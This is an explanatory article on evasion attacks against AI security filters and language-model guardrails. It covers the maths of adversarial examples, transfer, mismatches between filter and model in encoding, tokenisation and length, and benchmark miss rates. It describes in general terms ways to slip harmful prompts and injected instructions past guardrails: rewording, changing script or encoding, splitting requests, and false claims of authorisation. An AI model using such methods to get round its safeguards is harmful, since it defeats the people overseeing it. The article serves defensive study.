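# Evasion attacks on AI security filters: why altered inputs go undetected and what layered detection can do

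## What is an AI security filter, and what counts as evading it?

An AI security filter is a system that scores an input or output for signs of harm, then blocks it, passes it, or escalates it to a person or a more accurate system. Email providers use filters to catch spam and phishing, antivirus companies use them to catch malicious files, and AI developers use them to check a model's prompts and answers. An evasion attack alters a harmful input so that a filter already in use misjudges it, while the input still serves the attacker's purpose. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such attacks, grew largely out of work on spam filters in the early 2000s. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for the field.

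### Where filters sit

Most filters check what an untrusted party sends as it enters a system. A spam filter reads a message before it reaches the inbox. A malware detector inspects a file before anyone opens it (static analysis) or records what the program does as it runs (dynamic analysis). Phishing detectors look for web pages that imitate someone else's login page. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing detector in which several models each analyse a different aspect of a page's image, and human analysts review the pages that the models mark as uncertain. Face verification protects accounts and benefit claims by comparing a person's face with an identity document. Content moderation screens what users post on a platform.

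A guardrail is a filter that sits before, after or around a language model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents two guardrails that sit in front of the model. The smaller has 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and runs on every request as a lightweight first check, while the larger has 4 billion and does heavier classification. Other guardrails read the model's answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a model that suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the answer is unsafe, so a filter that read only the question would miss the problem. Programmable frameworks such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails apply rules to the whole exchange. A model that reads web pages or email on a user's behalf also needs a check on that material, because the user did not write it.

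### From a score to a verdict

Filters of all these kinds typically reduce the input to a number and compare the number with a threshold. Spam filtering shows the arithmetic in its simplest form. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, analysed a naive Bayes filter, which treats each word or other feature of a message as a separate piece of evidence. For every feature the filter takes the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, and it adds up the logarithms:

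log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(featureᵢ | spam) / P(featureᵢ | legitimate)]

A word that is ten times as common in spam as in ordinary mail raises the total, and a word more common in ordinary mail lowers it. The filter flags the message if the total exceeds the threshold.

The threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the formula that Dalvi and colleagues use, the filter flags a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed a ratio: the benefit of passing a legitimate message instead of blocking it, divided by the benefit of blocking a spam message instead of passing it. Suppose a correct verdict scores 1 point, passing a spam message scores −1, and blocking a legitimate message scores −10. The ratio is then (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5, so the odds of spam must be above 5.5 to 1, a probability of about 85 per cent.

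Guardrails work with less readable evidence, but the last step is the same. In the design that Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, studied, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) turns the text into a long list of numbers x. A final layer weights these numbers, adds them up and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w · x + b), and the filter flags the text if score > τ

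Here w holds the weights, b is a constant, σ is the squeezing function and τ is the threshold. Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail, is a language model that writes either "safe" or "unsafe", and its score is instead the probability it gives to that first word.

Kezins and colleagues ran their classifiers at two thresholds, which shows how much freedom the operator has in choosing one. The first threshold maximized the difference between the share of harmful inputs caught and the share of harmless inputs flagged. The second was low enough to catch every harmful example in their evaluation set, regardless of how much harmless text it also flagged.

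A table of counts makes the resulting error rates concrete. The figures are invented, for a filter that handles 10,000 messages in a day:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the filter passes, here 10 of 100, or 10 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1 per cent. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, here 1.89 per cent. An operator can read the flag rate from the logs, but measuring the other two rates requires someone to establish which messages were harmful. A lower threshold reduces misses but raises false alarms. Even at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, more than half of the flagged messages in this example are harmless, because harmless messages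 are so much more common.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed, and it depends on what a study counts as success. Suppose attackers rework and resend the 90 messages the filter caught, and 45 get through, but 9 of those are now too garbled for any recipient to act on. The success rate is 50 per cent if the study counts every message that gets through, or 40 per cent if it counts only those that still work. The rate tends to be higher than either if the study allows several tries per message and counts the message as a success once any try gets through.

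None of these figures follows from the 10 per cent miss rate. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) explains why. Ordinary evaluation assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones, but an attacker deliberately changes them to get past the filter.

### The two conditions of evasion

An attack counts as evasion only if the filter misjudges the altered input and the input still does what the attacker wants. Biggio and colleagues framed this as a constrained optimization problem. Let g(x) be the filter's score, with values below zero meaning "legitimate", and let x⁰ be the harmful input the attacker starts from. The attacker looks for an x that makes g(x) as low as possible while keeping the distance d(x, x⁰) within a limit d_max. They assumed the attacker wants a score well below zero, because an operator could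 catch an input that scores just below it by moving the threshold slightly.

The limit on distance represents what the attacker cannot change without ruining the attack, and this varies by domain. Dalvi and colleagues describe a spammer who will not alter his emails so much that they stop selling his product. Malicious code must still run after it is altered. Biggio and colleagues considered it infeasible to remove content from PDF files, so their simulated attacker could only add it. A prompt that gets past a guardrail must still be intelligible to the model behind it.

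An altered input doesn't have to look unchanged to humans to count as evasion, although the best-known examples are images with imperceptible changes. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) say the main misconception about evasion is that altered inputs must differ as little as possible from the originals. Small changes help researchers measure how unstable a model is, but an attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works if a larger one is more reliable and has no drawback.

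The requirement that the input still works also rules out many apparent evasions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers who applied image-style attacks to network traffic and phishing data produced examples that could not exist as real traffic or pages. The 2026 work by Kezins and colleagues raises the same issue for guardrails. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, recorded how each one represented 10,000 toxic examples internally, and drew boxes around those representations. They then checked mathematically whether any point inside a box would score below the threshold, and in every configuration some point did. But nobody can turn such a point back into a sentence, and the boxes also enclose space that may contain no real sentences. The result proves that the filters offer no guarantee over those regions, but not that an attacker could reach the gaps with actual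 text.

### Poisoning, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Evasion leaves the filter unchanged, while a poisoning attack corrupts the data the filter learns from, so the trained filter is already flawed. In an early case from 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on messages labelled as spam that contained long runs of ordinary words, and the filter began to flag legitimate mail. A backdoor attack combines the two methods. The attacker first teaches the model to react wrongly to a particular pattern and later sends inputs that contain it. Vassilev and colleagues note that this is the only type of attack in the literature that needs control over both training data and later inputs.

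Jailbreaks and prompt injections target a generative model rather than a filter. NIST's taxonomy lists them under generative AI and lists evasion under predictive AI, meaning systems that output a label or a number. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. It has to overcome the model's trained tendency to refuse, and without a filter to get past, it isn't an evasion attack. If a guardrail stands in front of the model, the prompt has to get past the guardrail first, so a successful jailbreak of a guarded system includes an evasion attack.

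Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's or operator's. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in a web page, email or document that the model will read, and the victim is often the user. This works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. In what NIST calls direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding text, and the term overlaps with jailbreaking. Developers have built filters that scan incoming documents for planted instructions, and disguising the instructions to get past these filters fully counts as evasion.

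The overlap makes attack success rates hard to compare. The rate reported for a jailbreak may describe the model alone, the guardrail alone or the two together, and a high rate against the model alone is weak evidence of how often the guardrail would have caught the same prompts.

### What the attacker can observe

How hard evasion is depends heavily on what the attacker knows, and Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks into three classes on that basis.

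In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and can calculate how any change to the input would change the score. Few outsiders know this much, but researchers assume it to test a filter against the worst case. NIST's definition also includes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

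A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the filter. They may know its architecture but not its parameters, or they may know which features it extracts and have access to similar data. They can use this knowledge to train a substitute filter and develop inputs that evade it. They then rely on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another.

A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the filter's output. NIST distinguishes attackers who see the filter's confidence scores from those who see only the final label. Scores are more useful to an attacker because they show whether an alteration helped a little, even if the input is still blocked. Operators can therefore make attacks harder by returning less detail and capping the number of queries, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that such limits can also interfere with legitimate use.

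Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Anyone who attacks a malware detector knows that it detects malware and has a fair idea of the kind of data it was trained on. To decide what to change in a file, the attacker must also at least guess whether the detector analyses the file's contents or its behaviour.

Openly released guardrails complicate the scheme further, because anyone can study them as a white-box attacker would. Inan and colleagues published Llama Guard's parameters so that others could use and adapt it, and *HaloGuard 1.0* is also openly released. An outsider may still not know whether a given product uses such a filter, what threshold it applies, or what other checks surround it.

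### From spam filters to guardrails

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues observed that spam filters worked well when new, but spammers then learned to pad their messages with innocent words and disguise suspicious ones, and somebody had to rebuild the filter by hand. They modeled the problem as a game in which the spammer finds the lowest-cost set of changes that brings a message under the filter's threshold, and makes them if the gain exceeds the cost. The filter's designer anticipates this strategy and adjusts the filter to it. In their spam experiments, the adjusted filter could greatly outperform the standard one. The analysis assumed that each side knows all the other's costs, which they admitted was unlikely. Lowd and Meek studied the same problem at about the same time.

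Spammers also used tactics that researchers had not modeled. Starting in 2005, they put their text in attached images, as Biggio and Roli recount. When filters began extracting text from the images, spammers added visual noise similar to that in the CAPTCHA puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

The early results concerned linear filters, which add up weighted evidence, and some researchers hoped that more complex models would be harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy worked for only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files. Later that year Biggio and colleagues, a team that included Šrndić and Laskov, designed an attack for nonlinear models and found that such PDF detectors were easy to evade, which meant the earlier attack had been too weak to show how strong the detector was.

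In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) came upon the same phenomenon while studying what image-recognition networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. The changes they found were almost imperceptible, though they had expected visible changes to the objects in the picture. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data. Random noise did far less damage. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still classified about half of the images correctly under noise that left them hardly readable, but it classified none of the deliberately altered ones correctly. The researchers named the altered images "adversarial examples", and interest in the subject spread well beyond security research.

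Language models led to a new kind of filter. Developers first used existing content-moderation services, such as Google's Perspective API. Inan and colleagues found these a poor fit because they did not distinguish users' prompts from models' responses, enforced a fixed policy, could not be retrained by customers, and ran on small models. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Its input included the policy, so an operator could substitute other categories of harm.

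Many others followed. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents safety classifiers for Polish, lists ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard among them. Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and has a middle verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) faults earlier guardrails for still depending on the categories they learned in training. In May 2026, *Opir* described the field as dominated by guardrails built on general-purpose language models. It offered a classifier with 996 labels, whereas Llama Guard had begun with six categories of harm.

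All of these are classifiers that output a score or a label, which puts them in the same position as the spam filters of 2004. Kezins and colleagues point out that the safety claims made for them rest on red-teaming, or authorised attempts to defeat a system in order to find its weaknesses, which can only show that the attacks tried did not work. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a guardrail built from a language model may also fail on the same inputs as the model it is supposed to protect.

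## Why can a small change to an input change a filter's verdict?

A small change to an input can change a filter's verdict for three reasons. Many filters compute a score from a large number of weak signals, and small shifts in the same direction across all of them add up. A filter may also read an input differently from the system it protects, so the system receives something the filter never properly examined. The input may also lack the information that separates a harmful use from an ordinary one. Fixing one of these problems usually does little to fix the others.

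### Many small shifts add up

Any filter that compares a score with a threshold divides possible inputs into a region it flags and a region it passes. The border between them is called the decision boundary, and an evasion attack moves a harmful input across it. How much the attacker has to change the input depends on how far its score is from the threshold and how steeply the score changes as the input is altered.

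With a linear filter, anyone who knows the weights can calculate this exactly. Take the weighted sum that guardrails use, here over n features and without the squeezing function:

score = w · x + b, and the filter flags the input if score > 0

Suppose an attacker may change every feature by at most ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the largest possible effect. To lower the score, the attacker reduces every feature that has a positive weight by ε and raises every feature that has a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

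ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where m is the mean absolute weight. With 1,000 features, a mean absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5. Changing one average feature by the same amount shifts the score by only 0.005.

A shift of 5 can easily decide the verdict. A guardrail's squeezing function converts a score of 3 into a probability of harm of about 95 per cent. The attack lowers the score to −2, which corresponds to about 12 per cent. The attacker could have stopped much earlier, because the absolute weights sum to 50 and a change of 3/50 = 0.06 in every feature is enough to lower the score to the boundary.

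Random changes of the same size do far less, because most of them cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, the typical effect grows with the square root of the number of features instead of the number itself:

| Change to the input | Effect on the score |
|---|---:|
| One average feature, by 0.1 | 0.005 |
| All 1,000 features by 0.1, each up or down at random | about 0.16 in either direction |
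| All 1,000 features by 0.1, each in the direction that lowers the score | −5 |

This explains why the networks that Szegedy and colleagues had tested a year earlier withstood heavy noise but failed on faint deliberate changes. An operator who tests a filter with random typing errors therefore learns little about how it will perform against an attacker.

Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the calculation on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6 per cent of the original digits, but 99 per cent after they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction that most increased the model's error. People can still read the altered digits easily.

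But linearity alone doesn't make a filter fragile. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes Tanay and Griffin's finding that linear models can avoid this sensitivity. For example, if a filter relies on ten strong features, each with a weight of 0.5, its absolute weights sum to 5, so by the formula the same attack shifts its score by only 0.5. The danger comes from spreading a decision over many weak features, which is how *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states the condition. A filter's designer can't always avoid this, because many kinds of harmful content lack a small set of features that reliably identify them.

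### How far this carries over to neural networks

Most modern filters are neural networks, which are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear to be attacked as if they were. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The most common part, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of many flat pieces joined at the edges, and the linear calculation is exact within each piece. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network this way, and it misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits.

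*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation with a new method for calculating exactly how a network's output changes along a straight line through an input. If the explanation were right, an image and its altered version should lie in the same linear region of the network. They did not, and the line towards the altered version crossed noticeably more regions than lines in random directions. The paper treats this as refuting the assumption behind the linear explanation.

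*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that in networks with random weights, a small change to the input that flips the sign of the output almost always exists. The result holds for a fixed number of layers and a wide range of layer widths. Relative to the size of the input, the change needed shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of input features, so an input with 100 times as many features needs a relative change about a tenth as large. The proof works because the slope of the function the network computes barely changes near an input, even where the function's flat pieces meet.

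These two results can both be true because a path may cross many pieces that all slope in nearly the same direction. But the proof covers only random weights, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks remain nearly linear after training. They also showed that very deep random networks compute an almost constant function, so changing the input would not flip the verdict. The linear argument therefore explains why inputs with many features are risky, but it does not fully explain the behavior of any trained filter.

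Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the shape of the regions instead of the slope of the score. They generated images that a network assigned to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90 per cent confidence, and estimated the number of independent directions in which those images varied. Small colour images described by 3,072 numbers varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10 or 20, depending on the method. A region that extends in almost every direction takes up so much of the space that any picture, whatever it shows, lies close to it.

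On their account, networks with smaller regions should be harder to fool, and they found this pattern across 18 networks. Even the most robust of the 18 assigned vastly more images to a class than people would. All of this evidence comes from images. If the same is true of security filters, the region that a filter confidently passes contains many inputs that resemble no legitimate message, and a harmful input is never far from that region.

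### Features that are predictive but easy to change

None of this explains why training produces filters that depend on so many fragile signals. According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the signals are there because they work. Let y be +1 for a harmful input and −1 for a harmless one, and let f(x) be a feature, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the right answer:

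average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every input:

average of [the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps a filter classify ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change it while keeping the input malicious. Suppose a phishing filter learns that fraudulent messages tend to have irregular spacing. This clue improves the filter's accuracy on everyday mail, but a fraudster can fix the spacing without changing the request for money. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered examples, so it doesn't favor clues that an attacker can't remove.

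Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training a network on images whose labels looked wrong to people. They altered each image very slightly so that an existing network assigned it to some other class, chosen at random, and then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes, it got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. The slight alterations must therefore have carried real information about what cats and dogs look like to a network. In a harder version, they altered and relabelled all the images in each class as the same wrong class, so what people could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7 per cent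 right.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They built a training set that kept only the features a robust network used, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. This result has held up less well. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, the new network classified only 2.0 per cent of images correctly under a standard attack. A network that had gone through adversarial training, which uses altered inputs with their correct labels, classified 61.6 per cent correctly. They found that the supposedly cleaned images still contained non-robust features, so removing these features from data appears to be harder than showing that they exist.

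Crawford and colleagues also argue that non-robust features explain only some attacks. They trained four more copies of each network, differing only in their random starting points, and checked whether an altered image also changed the copies' answers. If it did, the alteration had probably used a real pattern in the data. They called an alteration that affected only the original network an adversarial bug, meaning a blind spot of that network. Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the permitted change was very small, while larger changes mostly exploited features of the data.

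The distinction matters in practice because bugs often stop working when the image changes slightly. Crawford and colleagues made altered images that fooled one network but not its copies, then applied the mild flips, crops and rotations used in training. About 86 per cent of the images went back to the correct label. Ordinary attack images kept their wrong label about 95 per cent of the time after the same changes. A defence that slightly perturbs its inputs could therefore look effective when tested on bugs but do almost nothing against attacks that use real patterns.

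Recent work has looked for the mechanism inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that no explanation has won wide acceptance and propose superposition, a network's habit of storing more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space, and when there are too many, the directions overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write what the network reads off for feature j as

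aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

Here aⱼ is how strongly feature j is present, and vⱼ is its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so this interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features that all distort feature j the same way, and their contributions add up as they did in the linear filter.

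Gorton and Lewis studied superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, they found that more superposition made a network easier to fool, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They had only indirect evidence for a real image classifier, because nobody can yet measure or control superposition in one. Stevinson and colleagues calculated which input changes should best fool their own artificial networks, and the attacks they then ran closely matched the prediction. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability but not necessary.

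Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this mechanism to the features described by Ilyas and colleagues. In an artificial dataset with 30 robust and 70 non-robust features, adversarial training led the network to drop exactly the 70 non-robust features. This is unsurprising, since Elimadi made them thirty times fainter than the robust ones, and a fixed amount of disturbance drowns out faint features first. Whether fragile features in real filters are fragile for the same reason remains an open question.

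### Why an input that fools one model often fools another

Non-robust features can explain transfer, where an attack on one model also fools another. Two models that learn from similar data are likely to pick up the same fragile clues, so an alteration that flips those clues will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by attacking one network and training five network designs on the resulting mislabelled images. The better a design learned from those images, the more often attacks on the original network also fooled a normally trained network of that design.

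Stevinson and colleagues reproduced the effect under controlled conditions. By changing which features tended to occur together in their artificial data, they made separately trained networks arrange their features more or less alike. As the arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5 per cent to 98 per cent. Adversarial bugs, by contrast, are specific to one network and by definition mostly fail on its copies.

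Transfer also depends on the two models involved. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Demontis and colleagues that identified two main factors: how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute model is on which the attacker develops the input. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In an early test by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network with adversarial training misclassified 19.6 per cent of the inputs developed against an ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9 per cent of those developed against the adversarially trained one.

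Many guardrail developers start from the same few open language models and train on overlapping collections of harmful prompts. Attackers may therefore find a public guardrail to be a good substitute for a company's private one, and adding a second guardrail with the same origins gives less protection than its own miss rate suggests.

### Why text and software constrain an attacker more than images do

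The linear calculation depends on an attacker being able to change every feature slightly. This is nearly true of images, because even a small colour picture consists of thousands of brightness values, and an attacker can raise or lower each one by an amount that nobody notices. In text, the attacker has to replace, delete or add whole words, and any of these changes may alter what the message means.

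Suppose the toy filter's 1,000 features record which of 1,000 words appear in a message. Swapping one word for another switches one feature off and another on. With average weights, a swap lowers the score by at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so a shift of 5 takes 50 well-chosen swaps, which is more words than many messages contain. An attacker who knows which words have the largest weights needs fewer swaps, but each replacement still has to make sense.

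Neural text filters make the steps less abrupt but don't remove them. Small changes to a filter's internal representation of a text can flip its verdict, as small changes to pixels can. But there may be no sentence that produces those changes, as with the gaps that Kezins and colleagues found.

Software restricts an attacker's changes even more, because its parts depend on one another. Changing one property of a program often forces changes elsewhere, and a single mistake can stop the program from running. Vassilev and colleagues describe work by Pierazzi and colleagues on the difference between feature space, the measurements a detector takes, and problem space, the actual programs. An attacker may know which measurements would pass but be unable to write working malware that produces them. Pierazzi and colleagues did build such programs for Android, so the constraint makes evasion harder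 but not impossible.

Text and software give an attacker more freedom in another respect. A writer can replace every word of a fraudulent email, and it can still serve its purpose. The new version may be very far from the old one in the filter's feature space, so a guarantee that no change smaller than ε alters the verdict does not cover a paraphrase. Some researchers have responded by defining permitted changes by meaning instead of distance, an approach that La Malfa and Kwiatkowska call semantic robustness. This describes the problem better but is harder to compute, because no formula can determine whether two sentences mean the same thing.

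### When the filter and the system read the same input differently

Some evasions involve no fragile features at all. The filter judges correctly what it has read, but the system behind it reads something else.

This problem appeared in network security in the 1990s. Intrusion detection systems check the traffic going to a computer for known attacks. That traffic travels in small packets, which the receiving computer puts back together. In 1998 Ptacek and Newsham described how a detector and a computer could assemble the same packets into different messages, because machines resolved irregular or ambiguous traffic in different ways. The detector assembled a harmless message while the computer assembled the attack. A better list of known attacks would not have helped, because the detector's version did not contain the text it was supposed to match. To be reliable, the detector would have had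 to predict how every machine behind it would interpret every irregularity.

A filter that matches raw characters may treat two versions of a sentence as unrelated even though a person, or a capable model, reads them as the same. This can happen because the same text can be represented in different ways. Computers store characters as numbers, following a rule called an encoding. Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all the world's scripts, often allows several number sequences for text that looks the same on screen. Documents and web pages add their own formatting. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list changes of formatting, script, word boundary and language among the ways attackers get past guard models while preserving meaning, and conclude that matching words alone is fragile.

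Models also differ in how they split text into tokens, the short chunks they process, because each model has its own vocabulary of tokens. An unusual spelling may leave a word recognisable to one model but break it into unfamiliar fragments for another. If the filter receives the fragments, it bases its score on combinations that were rare in its training data, while the protected model may still identify the word from the surrounding text.

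A filter's length limit can also affect its verdict. Every model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a filter that must run quickly and at low cost often has a lower limit than the model it protects. When an input exceeds that limit, the operator has to either cut it short, so the filter never reads the end, or split it into parts. Parts that look harmless separately may still form a harmful request together.

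Finally, the protected model is usually much larger than its guardrail and can process languages and notations that the guardrail handles poorly. In August, Townsend (2026) reported in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* that researchers had got concealed instructions past the safeguards of major AI models.

### Three ways to narrow the gap in reading

**Normalisation** converts different forms of the same content into one standard form before inspection. In 2001, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich proposed a device that rewrites ambiguous incoming network traffic so that the detector and the receiving computer can read it only one way. Normalising text makes many variants of a message identical, so they get the same score and an attacker gains nothing by switching between them.

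Input normalisation covers only the variations its designers anticipated. Paraphrase and translation get past it because they change the words, not just their form. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore treat it as one part of a defence, alongside detection based on meaning, more robust models, and controls on what the system may do afterwards.

The operator must also decide which version the model receives. If the filter inspects a normalised copy and the model receives the original, the two still process different texts. Giving the model the normalised copy avoids this, but any damage from the conversion ends up in the user's work.

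Normalisation damages some languages more than others. Unicode defines mild forms that merge only equivalent sequences and rarely do harm. An aggressive filter may also strip accents, delete invisible characters, or convert letters that look alike into a single alphabet. These changes leave English almost intact. In Vietnamese, however, *ma* means "ghost" and *má* means "mother", so stripping the marks merges different words. Persian and several South Asian languages use invisible characters to control how neighbouring letters join, and deleting them produces misspellings. A filter that flags mixed alphabets will also flag legitimate text, such as a Russian sentence that names an American company in Latin letters.

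People who write in these languages then get more false alarms or worse answers than people who write in English. Rules specific to each language reduce the problem, but the filter must first identify the language, which is difficult in short or mixed-language messages. Another option is to score the original and the normalised copy separately and escalate only when the verdicts differ. This preserves the user's text but requires a second pass through the filter, and it still misses any variation that the normalisation does not cover.

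A filter can inspect content in the form the model receives if it runs at the last step before the model, after the application has opened the attachments, extracted the text, shortened it and combined it with other material. If the filter also splits text into the same tokens as the model and accepts the same length, most accidental differences between their inputs disappear. This is often the easiest improvement to make, since it mainly changes the order of the application's steps.

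Even when a small filter receives exactly the same tokens as the model, it can misinterpret a request in a language it handles poorly. Checking the input also does not cover what happens later. The model may convert or assemble material as it works, or fetch a web page that was not part of the checked input. Covering these cases requires further checks on what the model retrieves and writes.

**Reading the model's own activations** goes furthest toward preventing a mismatch between how the filter and the model interpret an input. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, and an activation probe is a small classifier that reads them. The probe therefore works from the protected model's own interpretation instead of forming a separate one. If the model has decoded a disguised request, its activations are likely to reflect this.

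A probe inherits the model's misunderstandings, and it requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model from its developer don't have. It is also still a classifier with a decision boundary. The interference that Stevinson and colleagues describe happens in the internal space that a probe reads, so a signal for "harmful request" may overlap with signals for unrelated things. An attacker can influence the values in that space only indirectly, by choosing the input, which makes the attack harder than in the toy example but doesn't guarantee that it will fail. How much probes add in practice depends on the other layers of detection.

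### When the input does not contain the answer

Sometimes a filter can't give the right verdict even though it reads the input correctly and has no fragile features to exploit. For example, an email asking an accounts department to pay an invoice into a new bank account might come from a supplier who has changed banks or from a fraudster. If the fraudster copies the supplier's wording exactly, any filter that looks only at the text must treat the two messages alike.

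Suppose 50 such messages arrive with identical text, and one is fraudulent. The filter can pass all 50 and miss the fraud, or flag all 50 and raise 49 false alarms. Changing the threshold only switches between these outcomes. More training data won't help either, because it would contain the same text with both labels. Adversarial training requires an altered input to have one correct label, but here the label depends on who sent the message.

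A very small edit can also be decisive when a fraudulent email has only one giveaway, such as an odd greeting. Once the sender corrects it, the email looks like the many ordinary payment requests the filter receives, and scoring it like them is correct.

Requests to AI models have the same ambiguity. A security professional testing an employer's network and a criminal breaking into it may ask for identical help, and the model can't tell from the words alone whether a claim of authorisation is true. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* cites an analysis by the security group Cisco Talos in which attackers mostly got the help they wanted by making such a claim.

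A system's capabilities matter as much as who is asking. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database. A guardrail sold for both uses therefore cannot give one verdict on that string that is correct in both.

Inputs of this kind transfer between filters more reliably than any others, because the same overlap exists for every filter that uses only the text. Switching to a larger filter, or adding a second one that uses the same text, does not remove the overlap. Telling the supplier from the fraudster requires information from outside the message, such as the sender's past behaviour or the result of a call to a phone number already on file.

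## How often do filters miss altered inputs in tests?

How often filters miss altered inputs depends heavily on how researchers run the test. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) applied a fixed set of alterations to harmful prompts, and 15 guardrails missed between 13 and 41 per cent of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) let an automated attacker see the results and keep trying, and attacks on AI agents behind a single detector succeeded in 49 to 99 per cent of scenarios.

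### Tests with fixed alterations

Oblakov and colleagues tested 35 openly released guardrails, including one they developed for Russian and English. The 19 groups of test data included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. The median miss rate was 22.2 per cent and the median false alarm rate was 22.7 per cent.

For 15 of the guardrails they also published results before and after alteration. They took 345 harmful requests in Russian and made eight versions of each, changing the spelling, lettering or wording but keeping the meaning. The table shows six of the 15, with all figures in per cent:

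| Guardrail | Misses, original | Misses, altered | False alarms, original | False alarms, altered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5 | 13 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8 | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| SingGuard-2B | 12 | 24 | 1 | 4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 22 | 41 | 4 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38 | 16 | 7 | 24 |

Twelve of the 15 filters missed more harmful requests after the changes, often about twice as many. The three versions of Llama Guard missed fewer. Llama Guard 4 missed fewer because it flagged more altered text of every kind, and its false alarm rate more than tripled, so the drop in misses does not mean it had improved.

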